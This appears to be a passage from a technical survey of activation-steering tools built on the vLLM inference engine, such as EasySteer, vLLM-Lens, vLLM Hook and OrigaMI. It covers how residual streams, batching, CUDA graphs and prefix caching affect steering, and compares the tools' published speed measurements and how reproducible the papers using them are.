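In Transformers, a Llama layer returns the residual stream, but in vLLM it returns two tensors, the output of its MLP and the sum of everything before that. vLLM delays adding them so that the next layer can add them and normalise the result in one GPU operation. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which steers Qwen3 models to shorten their reasoning, therefore edits the sum of the two tensors.

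Plain steering survives a mistake here. The next layer adds the tensors anyway, so a hook that adds $\alpha v$ to only one of them still gives the right total. But any edit that first measures the activation goes wrong. Vitenko, for example, scales the push to the length of the current activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,N$$

where $N$ is a direction of length 1. Take an invented activation $h = (30, 40)$, of length 50, which vLLM holds as an MLP output of $(6, -2)$ and an earlier sum of $(24, 42)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the push should have length 50. A hook that measures only the MLP output finds a length of about 6.3, so it steers at roughly an eighth of the intended strength. Extraction has the same problem. A script that records only the first tensor computes a steering vector from MLP outputs, and the result has the right width and the wrong content.

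vLLM also has no separate dimension for requests. It lays the tokens of all requests end to end in one tensor, with one row per token. Suppose that request A has a six-token prompt to process while B and C are each writing their next token. The pass then has eight rows, of which 0 to 5 belong to A, 6 to B and 7 to C. vLLM stores the boundaries as a short list, here [0, 6, 7, 8]. To steer only C, a tool has to look up row 7. On the next pass each request contributes one token, and C may be in row 2.

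The usual ways of telling a prompt from a reply do not work with this layout. In Transformers, a script can treat any pass with more than one token per sequence as the prompt. In vLLM, a pass that processes one user's prompt may also process part of the reply to another user. The engine also splits long prompts into chunks across several passes, so the first row of a chunk could be token 2,049 of its prompt.

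More rarely, the GPU runs out of memory, and vLLM can drop the cache of a half-finished request and recompute it later. It then processes the tokens already generated together, as it would a prompt. A tool that steers only generated tokens therefore needs to compare each token's position with the length of the original prompt. If it uses the number of tokens in the pass instead, it will leave those generated tokens unsteered during the recomputation.

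The hook may also not run while the model writes its reply. *CoRun* (2026), a paper on making serving engines give repeatable output, reports that engines record CUDA graphs for a set of batch sizes and commonly replay them while models write replies, but process prompts in eager mode because prompt lengths vary too much. In such an engine, a hook attached after the recording would steer the model only while it processes prompts. The user would see weak steering, with no error.

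vLLM also compiles the model's code by default, which creates a similar conflict. Python hooks make the GPU wait for the host computer and push the engine onto slower execution paths, according to Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. The simplest remedy is to start vLLM in eager mode.

The faster remedy is to make the edit part of the graph. A recorded edit can still treat requests differently, provided that it reads its instructions from a fixed place in GPU memory. For row $i$ of the batch, the graph computes

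$$h_i' = h_i + c_i\,v$$

Before each replay, the tool overwrites the list of coefficients $c$. In the eight-row example, it would write $\alpha$ for row 7 and zero for the rest. Padding rows also get zero. The GPU does the same operations each time, and only the numbers change.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the tool also has to apply the edit on the right ones. Tensor parallelism requires the same edit on every GPU. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, so an edit to layer 15, for example, can be applied only on the GPUs that hold that layer.

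### EasySteer

Like the Representation Engineering code, EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses wrappers, but nobody has to write the path to each layer. EasySteer keeps a registry of the class names that vLLM uses for decoder layers and wraps every matching layer as the model loads. The wrapper edits the layer's output and passes it on in its original format, which varies by architecture.

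In the form that the first release used, a steering request looks like this:

```python
llm = LLM(model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct",
          enable_steer_vector=True, enforce_eager=True)

happy = SteerVectorRequest(
    "happy", 1,
    steer_vector_local_path="happy.gguf",
    scale=2.0,
    target_layers=list(range(10, 26)),
    prefill_trigger_tokens=[-1],
    generate_trigger_tokens=[-1],
)
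llm.generate(prompt, sampling_params=params,
             steer_vector_request=happy)
```

The two trigger settings cover the prompt and the reply, and a value of −1 selects every token. A user can instead name particular tokens or positions, for example to steer only where the model starts a new paragraph. This is finer control than repeng or llama.cpp offers. To support it, EasySteer adds each request's stage and tokens to vLLM's record of the current pass.

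A request can also include several vectors, each with its own `VectorConfig`. If two of them apply to the same token, the user decides whether EasySteer adds them or gives one priority. With vectors of $(0, 8)$ and $(6, 0)$, adding gives $(6, 8)$, while priority applies only one of them. A paper that combines vectors in EasySteer needs to report this setting along with the coefficients.

Developers can add a steering method by writing a class that follows EasySteer's interface, without changing any model's code. The interface also covers mixture-of-experts models, where a method can change the scores used to choose which experts process a token. Xu and colleagues also reworked pyreft so that users can train LoReFT and similar learned edits in the same package.

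EasySteer later gained partial support for CUDA graphs. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes two modes. Simple steering with one vector runs inside the model's full graph. More complicated edits use a split mode, in which vLLM replays part of the graph, runs the edit from Python, and then replays the next part. Conditional steering, for example, can't use the full graph, so adding a condition to a request can change how the engine runs the model.

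To use EasySteer's precompiled files, users have to install it against a particular vLLM commit, according to SourcePulse's *EasySteer*, a 2026 summary of the repository. Compiling from source can take hours, though the developers also provide a Docker image. The commit identifies the exact version of the engine, which helps anyone rerunning an experiment, but users get vLLM's support for new models only after EasySteer's developers move to a later commit.

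### vLLM-Lens

vLLM-Lens leaves vLLM's own package in place and registers itself as a plug-in. Cooney (2026), in *vLLM-lens*, describes a design in which each request carries its own steering instructions in vLLM's ordinary sampling settings:

```python
from vllm import SamplingParams
from vllm_lens import SteeringVector

steer = SteeringVector(
    activations=v,
    layer_indices=[15],
    scale=alpha,
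    norm_match=False,
    position_indices=[pos],
)
params = SamplingParams(
    extra_args={"apply_steering_vectors": [steer]})
llm.generate(prompt, params)
```

The plug-in intercepts the call to `generate`, attaches PyTorch hooks if they aren't already there, and sends the vector to the workers, the processes that run the model on each GPU. During each pass, the hooks read vLLM's list of boundaries and the identity of each request. In the eight-row example, they would find that C occupies row 7 and steer only that row. After the pass, the plug-in returns any activations the user requested along with the reply. Under tensor parallelism, it steers on every GPU but records activations on only one, because each GPU has an identical copy of the residual stream.

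The `norm_match` flag apparently scales the vector to the length of the activation, which would change the meaning of `scale` when the flag is on. Cooney's example turns the flag on because it sets up an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations that a user inserts into its prompt. The request inserts an activation at one special token and loads a LoRA adapter that contains the oracle's trained weights.

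vLLM-Lens also works with Inspect, the institute's framework for evaluating models. A single batch can contain a steered request, a request whose activations feed a classifier, and an ordinary question. Before this, researchers often generated text with vLLM and then loaded the model again in Transformers to look inside it. The developers have used vLLM-Lens to run such classifiers on models of up to a trillion parameters, spread over several machines.

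In exchange, vLLM-Lens does less than EasySteer or nnsight. It reads and edits only the residual stream, and users have to change its source code to work with activations elsewhere in the model. Cooney doesn't mention CUDA graphs, but vLLM-Lens presumably relies on eager mode, since PyTorch hooks don't run when the engine replays a graph.

### vLLM Hook

IBM's package began when a colleague asked its developers whether their techniques worked on vLLM. Version 0, from March 2026, used a subclass of vLLM's GPU worker and replaced the method that loads the model. Version 1, from November, uses a setting that vLLM provides for plug-ins. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) implements the worker as a mixin, a set of extra methods that vLLM adds to its own worker class. Because the plug-in no longer replaces vLLM's worker, changes to vLLM's loading code are less likely to break it.

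The larger change is that version 1 records its steering and capture operations in the engine's CUDA graphs by default. Users can still install ordinary forward hooks, but these run only in eager mode. The hooks and the graphs use separate code, so anyone who develops a method with hooks and then switches to graphs should check that both give the same scores.

vLLM Hook keeps the details of an edit in a configuration file. For steering, it has roughly this form, though the names inside `steering` are only illustrative:

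```json
{
  "model_info": {
    "name": "granite3-8b-steer",
    "model_id": "ibm-granite/granite-3.1-8b-instruct"
  },
  "steering": {
    "method": "add",
    "coefficient": 8,
    "layers": [15],
    "vector_path": "cheerful.pt"
  }
}
```

A request can override these values. Ko and colleagues hope that developers will share such files. Each file records the model's name, the layers and the coefficient, but it only points to the vector, so developers would have to share the vector file as well.

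vLLM Hook doesn't create steering vectors. Its recommended procedure starts with a "build" step that doesn't need vLLM, where the user works out which internal states matter and how to change them. In practice, users will often extract a vector in Transformers and apply it in vLLM. The layer numbering, the place in the layer and the chat template then have to match across the two programs, and vLLM Hook can't check any of them from the vector file.

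Old scripts also need some changes. The class users call is now `MiaLLM` instead of `HookLLM`, and version 1 requires the second version of vLLM's model runner, which prepares and runs each batch. Ko and colleagues don't say which vLLM releases they tested. The README in IBM's *vLLM.hook* still described version 0 in August 2026, so a paper from that summer that refers to "vLLM Hook" without a version number probably means the older design.

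The three tools put different information into a request or its configuration:

| | EasySteer | vLLM-Lens | vLLM Hook v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Path to a file | The numbers themselves | Path to a file |
| Model | Set when the engine starts | Set when the engine starts | Named in the configuration |
| Layers | A list | A list | A list |
| Tokens | By stage, position or token | By position | No setting described |
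| Strength | Scale | Scale, with optional norm matching | Coefficient, with a named method |

A log of vLLM-Lens requests could preserve exactly what the user added, because each request contains the vector's values. One vector for a model of width 4,096 takes only about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. A log of file paths is useful only as long as nobody replaces the files. None of the three has an obvious place to record the chat template or the method that produced the vector, two gaps shared with GGUF control vectors.

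### nnsight's vLLM backend

With nnsight, the user loads the model through a vLLM class and writes edits in the same kind of `with` block as before. The request is therefore Python code, which has to fit vLLM's version of the model. For a Llama layer, the steering line would look something like this:

```python
lm.model.layers[15].output[0][:] += alpha * v
```

In vLLM, `output[0]` is the MLP output, one of the two tensors that make up the residual stream, so the line steers correctly. The same line in a recent version of Transformers has the `output[0]` bug described earlier and steers only the first prompt in each batch.

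Blum and colleagues list nnsight among the tools that always run in eager mode. Its vLLM backend has also depended on particular vLLM releases, and nnsight 0.6.3 supported only vLLM 0.15.1. That version had recently gained tensor parallelism but could not use pipeline parallelism. nnsight has since moved to 0.8, so these limits may no longer apply, but they still matter to anyone rerunning a script from that period.

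### Compiling edits into the graph with OrigaMI

EasySteer doesn't use the full graph for complicated edits, and nnsight doesn't use graphs at all. OrigaMI, a research system for vLLM by Blum and colleagues, aims to support complicated edits while keeping the graphs. A developer specifies which layers to read or change, what to compute and under what condition, and a compiler inserts these operations into the model before the engine records its graphs.

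The running example is the conditional refusal method from IBM's 2024 paper, with the test after layer 12 and the refusal vector applied at layers 15 to 23. Both operations are part of the graph, and the test result stays in GPU memory until the later layers use it, so no Python code has to run in between.

OrigaMI uses a table of bits, one for each combination of request and edit, to select which requests each edit applies to. It rewrites the table at every step, and each edit reads its bits to find which rows to change. An operator can also switch an edit off for all requests, without restarting the server, by disabling the edit's operations in the recorded graphs.

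With no edits applied, OrigaMI produced exactly the same tokens as unmodified vLLM. Blum and colleagues report that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a published refusal vector had the intended effect. For models without a published vector, they used random vectors, which are enough to measure speed but not to test whether the edit works. A developer also has to mark by hand where edits can be made in each new architecture.

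Inserting operations into a compiled model can slightly change its output, even if they only read activations. An inserted operation can stop the compiler from merging the steps on either side of it, which changes how the GPU rounds intermediate results. Yu and colleagues tested this with DMI-Lib, their tool for recording activations, which doesn't steer. On Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM, recording the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, while recording the attention queries and keys changed it at 16-bit precision. This is another reason to steer in the residual stream, and to run the baseline with the steering tool installed and its coefficient at zero.

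### One prefix, two requests

Prefix caching causes a problem that none of these designs solves by itself. Suppose two requests start with the same 1,000-token system prompt and continue with different questions. Request A applies steering at every token, after block 15 of a 32-block model, while request B has no steering.

If A arrives first, vLLM processes the system prompt with the vector applied and caches the keys and values. The keys and values from blocks 0 to 15 are normal, but those from blocks 16 to 31 are computed from steered activations. When B arrives, vLLM finds that its first 1,000 tokens match and reuses the cache. B's own tokens are unsteered, but in half of the model's blocks they attend to a steered system prompt.

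If B arrives first, the opposite error occurs. A reuses the unsteered system prompt, so its vector reaches only the question and the reply. With a 20-token question and a 100-token reply, about 120 tokens are steered instead of 1,120. Two steered requests interfere in the same way if they use different vectors, or different coefficients for the same vector.

The order in which requests arrive can therefore change an experiment's scores, even with the same configuration file. A natural procedure is to run the whole test set without steering and then again with it. If the cache still holds the prompts from the first run, the second run skips nearly all the prompt computation it was meant to steer. Reversing the order would instead contaminate the baseline with steered cache entries.

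The error arises because vLLM identifies a prefix by its token IDs. In *Customize prefix caching*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user who wanted to change the cache for another purpose found no plug-in mechanism for replacing it. However, vLLM does keep separate entries for different LoRA adapters, which alter activations as steering does. A request can also include a `cache_salt`, a string that restricts sharing to requests with the same string. vLLM introduced this for privacy, but a steering tool could derive the string from the vector, layers, coefficient and token settings, so that only requests with identical steering share cached work.

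Blum and colleagues acknowledge that OrigaMI doesn't currently support different edits on requests that share a cached prefix. Cooney's description of vLLM-Lens and the report on vLLM Hook v1 don't mention the problem, even though both tools allow different steering for each request. Xu and colleagues explain what EasySteer does when two vectors apply to the same token, but give no rule for differently steered requests that share a cached prefix. The code for these tools may handle this case, but until the developers document that, it is safer for users who steer prompts to turn prefix caching off or give each steering setup its own salt.

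Users can also test for a leaked vector. They can start the engine, send B alone, and save the probabilities for the first token of its reply. They can then restart the engine, send A followed by B, and compare B's first-token probabilities with the saved ones. Rounding causes tiny differences, but a leak should usually cause much larger ones.

Vitenko's method avoids the problem within a single reply because it leaves the prompt unsteered and adds its vector only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning.

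Prefix caching also interferes with extraction. The engine skips tokens in a cached prefix, so a hook can't record their activations and the request can return an incomplete set. According to SourcePulse, EasySteer's hidden-state extraction doesn't yet support prefix caching or chunked prompts.

### vLLM's own hidden-state extraction

vLLM's developers solved the extraction problem by storing the activations in the cache itself. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains the feature, which arrived in version 0.18.0. Its purpose is to train draft models for speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had code to pass these along.

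The extraction feature uses that code with a dummy draft model, whose attention layer computes nothing and only stores the activations it receives in its own KV cache. A connector, which vLLM normally uses to move cache data, then writes them to disk. The user configures both parts when starting the server. The `--speculative_config` option selects the method `extract_hidden_states` and lists the layers to save, while `--kv_transfer_config` names the connector and the folder for its files. Schmitt-Ulms's example for Qwen3-8B saves the layers with IDs 3, 18, 33 and 36.

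The server's response gives the path of a file containing the token IDs and one activation for each prompt token at each chosen layer. Because vLLM manages these activations like other cache data, prefix caching and chunked prompts still work. The design assumes that an activation depends only on its token and the tokens before it, which is true of an unsteered model but not of a steered one.

The feature can handle the extraction step of steering. CAA's contrast pairs include the answer letter, so the activation CAA needs is at a prompt token. If a method averages activations over a reply, the user can send the finished reply back as part of a new prompt. Layer numbers need care here too, because ID 18 is the output of block 17, so a vector extracted there should be applied at `layers[17]`.

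The files also get large. Activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt, and most steering methods would use only those from the last token. IBM's plug-in has a mode that saves just that token's activations. IBM also objects that vLLM's feature has to load a draft model, which leaves less room for the ordinary KV cache. Schmitt-Ulms describes the draft model as a dummy, so most of that memory must go to the stored activations.

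vLLM's feature can't steer, because it sends activations through the dummy model to disk and returns nothing to the main model's layers.

### Built-in steering in vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

As of November 2026, users still need a plug-in or a modified copy of vLLM to steer the models it serves. Ko and colleagues write that the engine supports neither reading nor changing important internal states. The claim about reading is out of date, because version 0.18.0 can export activations, and IBM compares the plug-in with that feature in its own repository. Nothing in vLLM's published design contradicts the claim about changing internal states.

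According to Schmitt-Ulms, most deployments never need hidden states, so the developers would not accept any added overhead or complexity on vLLM's "hot path", the code that every request runs through. They could meet that condition for extraction by reusing the draft-model code and the cache. The same concern would apply to steering, which can't avoid the hot path in this way because the edit has to take place between two layers of the main model. A correct version would also have to change how vLLM matches prefixes. This argument about steering is inferred from the extraction design, not announced by the maintainers.

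There is less evidence on the other engines. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues found that SGLang, another open serving engine, offered limited extraction or plug-in mechanisms, and that Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM could expose internal tensors for debugging. They don't report built-in steering in either. Based on a preliminary analysis, Blum and colleagues expect that OrigaMI could move to SGLang without fundamental changes, but they have built it only for vLLM.

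## What the speed measurements show

Developers of steering tools publish two kinds of speed figure. Overhead is how much steering slows an engine down. Speed-up is how much faster one tool runs than another. If one tool uses vLLM and the other uses Transformers, most of the speed-up may come from the engine. EasySteer's headline claim is a speed-up of up to 22.3 times over existing frameworks. Its overhead in the same test was 6.5%.

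Some of these figures measure throughput, in tokens per second across all requests. Others measure latency, usually the wait for the first token or the gap between later tokens.

### EasySteer's overhead

Xu and colleagues timed EasySteer on one Nvidia A6000 GPU. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers, on problems from a mathematics dataset. Their steering vectors contained only zeros, so the engine ran the steering computation without changing the length of the replies. A vector that shortened the replies could have made the tool look fast.

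The table shows how much of plain vLLM's throughput remained with steering on.

| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 | Many requests, up to 128 | Many requests, up to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 89% | 86% | 90% | 96% |
| One vector, all layers | 79% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 66% | 77% | 81% | 91% |

All-layer steering slowed the model least when it wrote long replies to many requests, with throughput falling from 7,563 to 7,074 tokens per second. Xu and colleagues highlight a range of 81% to 91% for three vectors, but this covers only the tests with many requests. Someone chatting with the model while no one else was using it would notice a larger slowdown.

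Much of the overhead probably comes from fixed work in each pass, such as finding out which tokens to steer, rather than from adding vectors. For a single long reply, plain vLLM took 14.7 milliseconds per token. Steering one layer added 2.3 milliseconds, and steering the other 27 as well added only another 0.5. In short replies, the first layer added 1.7 milliseconds and the other 27 added 2.3 together. With many requests, the engine does this fixed work once for a whole batch, which would explain why the percentage overhead is smaller.

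This fits the estimate in *On representation steering* that adding the steering vector takes almost no computation. The same post estimates that a 400-token steering prompt adds only 0.24% to the computation at a context of 4,096 tokens, but it counts a single attention head per layer. With all 32 heads of Llama 2 7B, the figure would be nearer 1.4%, which is still small. A steering tool that slows the engine by 10% therefore adds more time than such a prompt would.

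### Whether the baseline used CUDA graphs

*Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting serving engines faster, reports that launching GPU operations can take up a significant share of text generation time without CUDA graphs. The measured overhead of steering therefore depends heavily on whether the unsteered baseline used CUDA graphs.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether their baseline ran in eager mode, but their sample code starts vLLM that way. The baseline's speed also suggests it did. The model's weights take up about 3 gigabytes, and an A6000 can read 768 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 4 milliseconds. The baseline needed 14.7 milliseconds per token, and launch time could easily account for much of the rest. If both runs used eager mode, the table doesn't show how much speed is lost by turning off CUDA graphs, which vLLM uses by default.

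Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer in eager mode with vLLM using CUDA graphs. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two A100 GPUs and sent 250 prompts at once, each with 512 tokens of input and 128 of output. Across four steering methods, including one that steers at every layer and one that steers only when a condition holds, EasySteer's time between tokens was 148% to 510% longer than vLLM's, and its throughput was 56% to 82% lower.

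The baseline probably explains much of the difference from the 6.5% that Xu and colleagues found, but the tests also used different models, GPUs and steering methods. A faster GPU makes the problem worse, because it finishes each operation sooner and then waits for the next launch.

EasySteer did much better with CUDA graphs. In its full-graph mode, simple steering had about as little overhead as in OrigaMI, where it ranged from 0.5% to 5.6% across four measures of speed. In its split mode, EasySteer lost up to 39% of throughput and increased the gap between tokens by up to 68%. A paper that reports EasySteer's speed should therefore name the mode as well as the version.

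Blum and colleagues also tested two general frameworks, nnsight and TransformerLens. Steering a single layer increased the time between tokens by 154% in nnsight and 443% in TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% in OrigaMI. The TransformerLens result comes from a single run. TransformerLens also produced its first token 98% sooner than vLLM, so Blum and colleagues say time to first token is unsuitable for comparison. The vLLM figure probably includes time requests spent waiting in a queue.

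These results come from a team with a competing tool, but they are the closest thing to an outside test of EasySteer. Eager mode could still be faster for a researcher with a few dozen prompts, because it skips recording graphs. That step took about 70% of the 28 seconds needed to restart vLLM with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Where the 22-fold speed-up comes from

Xu and colleagues measured the speed-ups by steering every model layer with each of four tools. EasySteer ran on vLLM, and the other three ran on Transformers. The table gives tokens per second for replies of up to 2,048 tokens.

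| Tool | One request | Many requests | How it batched them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasySteer | 56.8 | 7,074 | Continuously |
| repeng | 34.7 | 317 | 64 at a time |
| EasyEdit2 | 33.9 | – | No batching |
| pyreft | 27.9 | 653 | 256 at a time |

EasySteer was about 1.6 times as fast as repeng with one request and 22.3 times as fast with many. Going from one request to many multiplied EasySteer's throughput by 124 and repeng's by 9, so batching accounts for a factor of nearly 14 in the 22.3-fold gain.

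A fixed batch wastes time when its replies differ in length. If four replies need 100, 200, 300 and 2,000 tokens, the batch runs for 2,000 steps and has room for 8,000 tokens, but it produces only 2,600 useful ones. Continuous batching avoids this waste. Batch size also affects speed. With one request, pyreft was slower than repeng, but with many requests it was twice as fast, using batches four times as large as repeng's.

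The comparison doesn't include Transformers without steering, so it doesn't measure how much repeng or pyreft slows the model. A researcher still benefits from the full speedup, whatever its cause. At these rates, generating 1,000 replies of 2,000 tokens each would take about an hour and three-quarters with repeng and less than five minutes with EasySteer. But another tool that keeps vLLM's batching could provide most of the same speedup.

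The claimed speed-up has also changed between versions of the paper, from 5.5 to 11.4 times in an earlier abstract to 10.8 to 22.3 times in the current one. Both ends of the range grew by a factor of 1.96. The team may have measured EasySteer again at nearly twice its earlier speed and kept the old results for the other tools, though other changes could have the same effect.

### vLLM-Lens and the cost of capturing activations

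The most widely quoted figures for vLLM-Lens come from a test of activation capture, not steering. Its developers used the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B to generate 1,000 replies to prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of nnsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM without capture.

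Plain vLLM must therefore have been about ten times as fast as Transformers in this test, so the speed-up again comes mainly from the engine. But a tool that runs on vLLM isn't always fast. nnsight on vLLM took about 30% longer than Transformers for the same job.

The vLLM-Lens team thinks most of this gap came from a problem in nnsight that a later change addressed. In a provisional test, the changed version matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The 10.6-fold figure therefore applies to one release of nnsight and is weak evidence about the library's design.

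The team ran all the tests on the computing cluster where it had tuned vLLM-Lens, which it acknowledges may favour its own tool. It tried to be fair to the Transformers-based tools by starting each at a batch size of 512 and halving it until the job fitted in memory. It also suggests that the test may understate the advantage of vLLM-Lens for audits that mix steering, classifiers and ordinary questions in one batch, but gives no timings for such audits.

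The 20% overhead also may not predict the overhead of steering. Steering could add less, because capturing has to copy activations off the GPU and steering can keep its vector there. But a tool that relies on eager mode could lose a larger share of its speed on a small model than on a large one such as OPT-30B, which gives the GPU more work per launch.

For larger models, the developers timed an evaluation of three lie-detection classifiers on 371 examples. Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on two H100 GPUs. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on sixteen. The developers couldn't compare these times with those of nnsight's vLLM version because it ran out of memory in their multi-machine tests, even with small models. The timings therefore don't measure a speed-up, and they also don't measure how much time steering adds.

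### DMI-Lib and the two costs of a hook

Yu and colleagues designed DMI-Lib, their capture tool, to keep copying from delaying the model. It inserts a small operation wherever the user wants to record an activation, which copies the activation into a reserved area of GPU memory. The model then continues while a separate process moves the data to the computer's main memory. Because the copy is itself a GPU operation, the engine can include it in a CUDA graph.

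In the first test of DMI-Lib, Hugging Face models answered 500 requests while seven places in every layer were recorded. DMI-Lib added an average of 3.6% to the running time, compared with 46.9% for PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for nnsight.

A smaller test is more useful for judging steering because it separates the delay caused by disturbing the model from the delay caused by moving data. When the team ran Qwen3-1.7B with a batch of 64 and replaced DMI-Lib's GPU copying with Python callbacks, the overhead while generating text rose from about 5% to 64%. Nearly 95% of the larger overhead came from slower computation, and the rest came from moving data. A steering hook doesn't need to move activations off the GPU, but it can still slow computation.

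Even DMI-Lib can't record everything without high overhead. Activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B take up 262 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. When DMI-Lib recorded 325 places at once, including attention patterns, while a model processed prompts, the data arrived faster than the link to main memory could carry it, and the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. Recording only some of the requests reduced it to 56% in one test, but the user then has no data for the others.

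### Two very different results for vLLM Hook

IBM presented timings for vLLM Hook at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In a steering demonstration with the small model Phi-3-mini, vLLM apparently took 2.67 seconds without steering and 2.71 with it, an overhead of 1.5%. Steering in Transformers took 25.1 seconds. In a second demonstration, vLLM Hook used an 8-billion-parameter model's attention to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the user's instructions. This detection added 1% to the running time, while asking the model a separate question about the prompt added 9%.

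Yu and colleagues found a far greater slowdown when they used vLLM Hook to capture activations at every layer. With only one request arriving per second, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. Later tokens took five to eight times as long as with plain vLLM. Yu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to hooks that make the model wait for each copy and prevent vLLM from using CUDA graphs. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per later token at up to 16 requests per second.

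The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. IBM's demonstrations used selected parts of a model, while Yu and colleagues copied activations from every layer. Neither result shows how much overhead steering many requests at once would add.

Both also predate version 1 of vLLM Hook, which uses CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues say that it has "only a small decoding overhead", but they give no number in their report and refer readers to a separate manuscript on the new design.

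IBM also reports that the plug-in's last-token mode is much faster than vLLM's own hidden-state extraction, and that the mode's running time doesn't grow with prompt length. But vLLM's feature saves hidden states for every prompt token, so the two do different amounts of work.

### What a neutral test would hold fixed

Each of these measurements comes from a team that develops its own tool. The measurements may still be accurate, but each team chose a task that suited its design and knew its own software best. A neutral test would run every tool with the same model, precision, GPUs and vLLM release, and with the same prompts, request rate, and steered layers and tokens. It would report results for one request as well as for many, and turn prefix caching off so that every tool does the same work.

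A tool that needs eager mode should go through five runs, each of which changes one thing:

| Run | What the change from the previous run measures |
|---|---|
| Plain vLLM with CUDA graphs | Starting point |
| Plain vLLM in eager mode | Cost of giving up the graphs |
| Tool installed, no request steered | Cost of having the tool present |
| Every request steered with a vector of zeros | Cost of the edit |
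| Every request steered with a real vector | Effect of longer or shorter replies |

For a tool that supports CUDA graphs, the tester would skip the eager run and keep graphs on throughout. Before timing anything, the tester should check that a real vector changes every reply in a batch, since a tool that fails to steer some requests could look very fast.

A change in reply length can outweigh the slowdown from steering. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used three vectors to stop the same 1.5-billion-parameter model from overthinking school mathematics problems. The average reply shrank by 40%, from 2,435 tokens to 1,460, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3%. Even at 77% of normal speed, the rate they measured for three vectors in a single long reply, the shorter reply would finish about 22% sooner. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same method shortened replies by only 13%,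 so at 77% of normal speed they would finish later than without steering.

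## Whether results and vectors were reused

### The code behind ten papers

Steering software saves the most work when people other than its developers use it. Ten papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how far that has happened. The selection favours papers that mention their code or settings, so the counts don't show how common each practice is.

Two of the papers steered with shared software, and both came from people who had built the software they used. AxBench used pyvene, which several of the same researchers had written. Xu and colleagues used their own library, EasySteer, to run SEAL, a published method that shortens reasoning models' answers.

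The other steering papers have their own code. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used CAA to steer thirteen models as the models wrote summaries. Its repository holds the code, the contrast pairs and the layers used for each model. The paper describes the layers only as "middle-to-late layers", so nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, released a repository for a method that sets a different steering strength at each token. They wrote their own steering code but reused other teams' tests. They tested the method on AxBench and on character traits, using two kinds of automatic judge from Chen and colleagues' (2025) work on persona vectors, one to score whether the trait appears and the other to score whether the text is coherent.

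*Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, also comes with source code. NeurIPS, whose checklist the paper fills in, does not require code if readers have another reasonable way to check the results. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives its vector as equations that need a layer and two other settings. Its code is due to be released after acceptance, and until then anyone who wants to try the method has to program it themselves.

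*Topological Steering* (2026) reports its settings in unusual detail. It steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15, chosen from layers 8 to 20, and applied the vector at the last prompt token with a coefficient of 1. It also lists the random seeds and the judges. But readers still need the code to tell whether "layer 15" means the output of block 15 or of block 14.

Only Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, built on another team's tool for editing or reading activations. They measured how much attention a search agent gives to old search results, and did no steering. They wrote a vLLM worker with a hook that they credit to the developers of IBM's vLLM Hook. It saves attention queries and keys so that a script can compute the attention weights later. Ko and colleagues provide a worker that does the same, `capture_qk`, and use it to detect prompt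 injection and rank documents. Zhang and colleagues found that the models attended much less to search results than to their own reasoning, and that attention to search results fell sharply for all but the most recent turns.

| Paper | Code for steering or capture | What a reader can get |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | pyvene | A benchmark and its results |
| Xu and colleagues | EasySteer | The library, example code and vectors |
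| SteeringSafety | Own version of five methods | A benchmark and its results |
| Vitenko | Own hook in vLLM | Code, settings and a checksum for the vector |
| Braun and colleagues | Own repository | Code, contrast pairs and layers |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Own repository | Code |
| *Angular Steering* | Own source code | Code |
| *Topological Steering* | Own pipeline | A table of settings and seeds |
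| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Own method | Equations, with code to follow |
| Zhang and colleagues | Own worker, based on vLLM Hook | Agent code and transcripts |

The table shows the code a reader would run, but not every package that code depends on. A team's own repository can still import a framework to edit the activations.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) give a much larger count in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, though it isn't specific to steering. They used a language model to help search more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 9,018 that ran open models locally. Three quarters of these linked to code or a project page, but only 3,860 (43%) had a GitHub repository with a file listing the required software, and such files don't always give exact versions. Of the 2,257 papers without a link to code, 36% named the engine that ran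 the model.

### Rebuilding one vector

VERS shows how useful a careful record can be. Vitenko built its steering vector with two companion models, one that describes an activation in words and another that turns a description back into an activation. At 35 points in one piece of reasoning, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted another step of the solution instead of a doubt. Vitenko then scaled each resulting change in the activation to length 1 and averaged them to get the vector.

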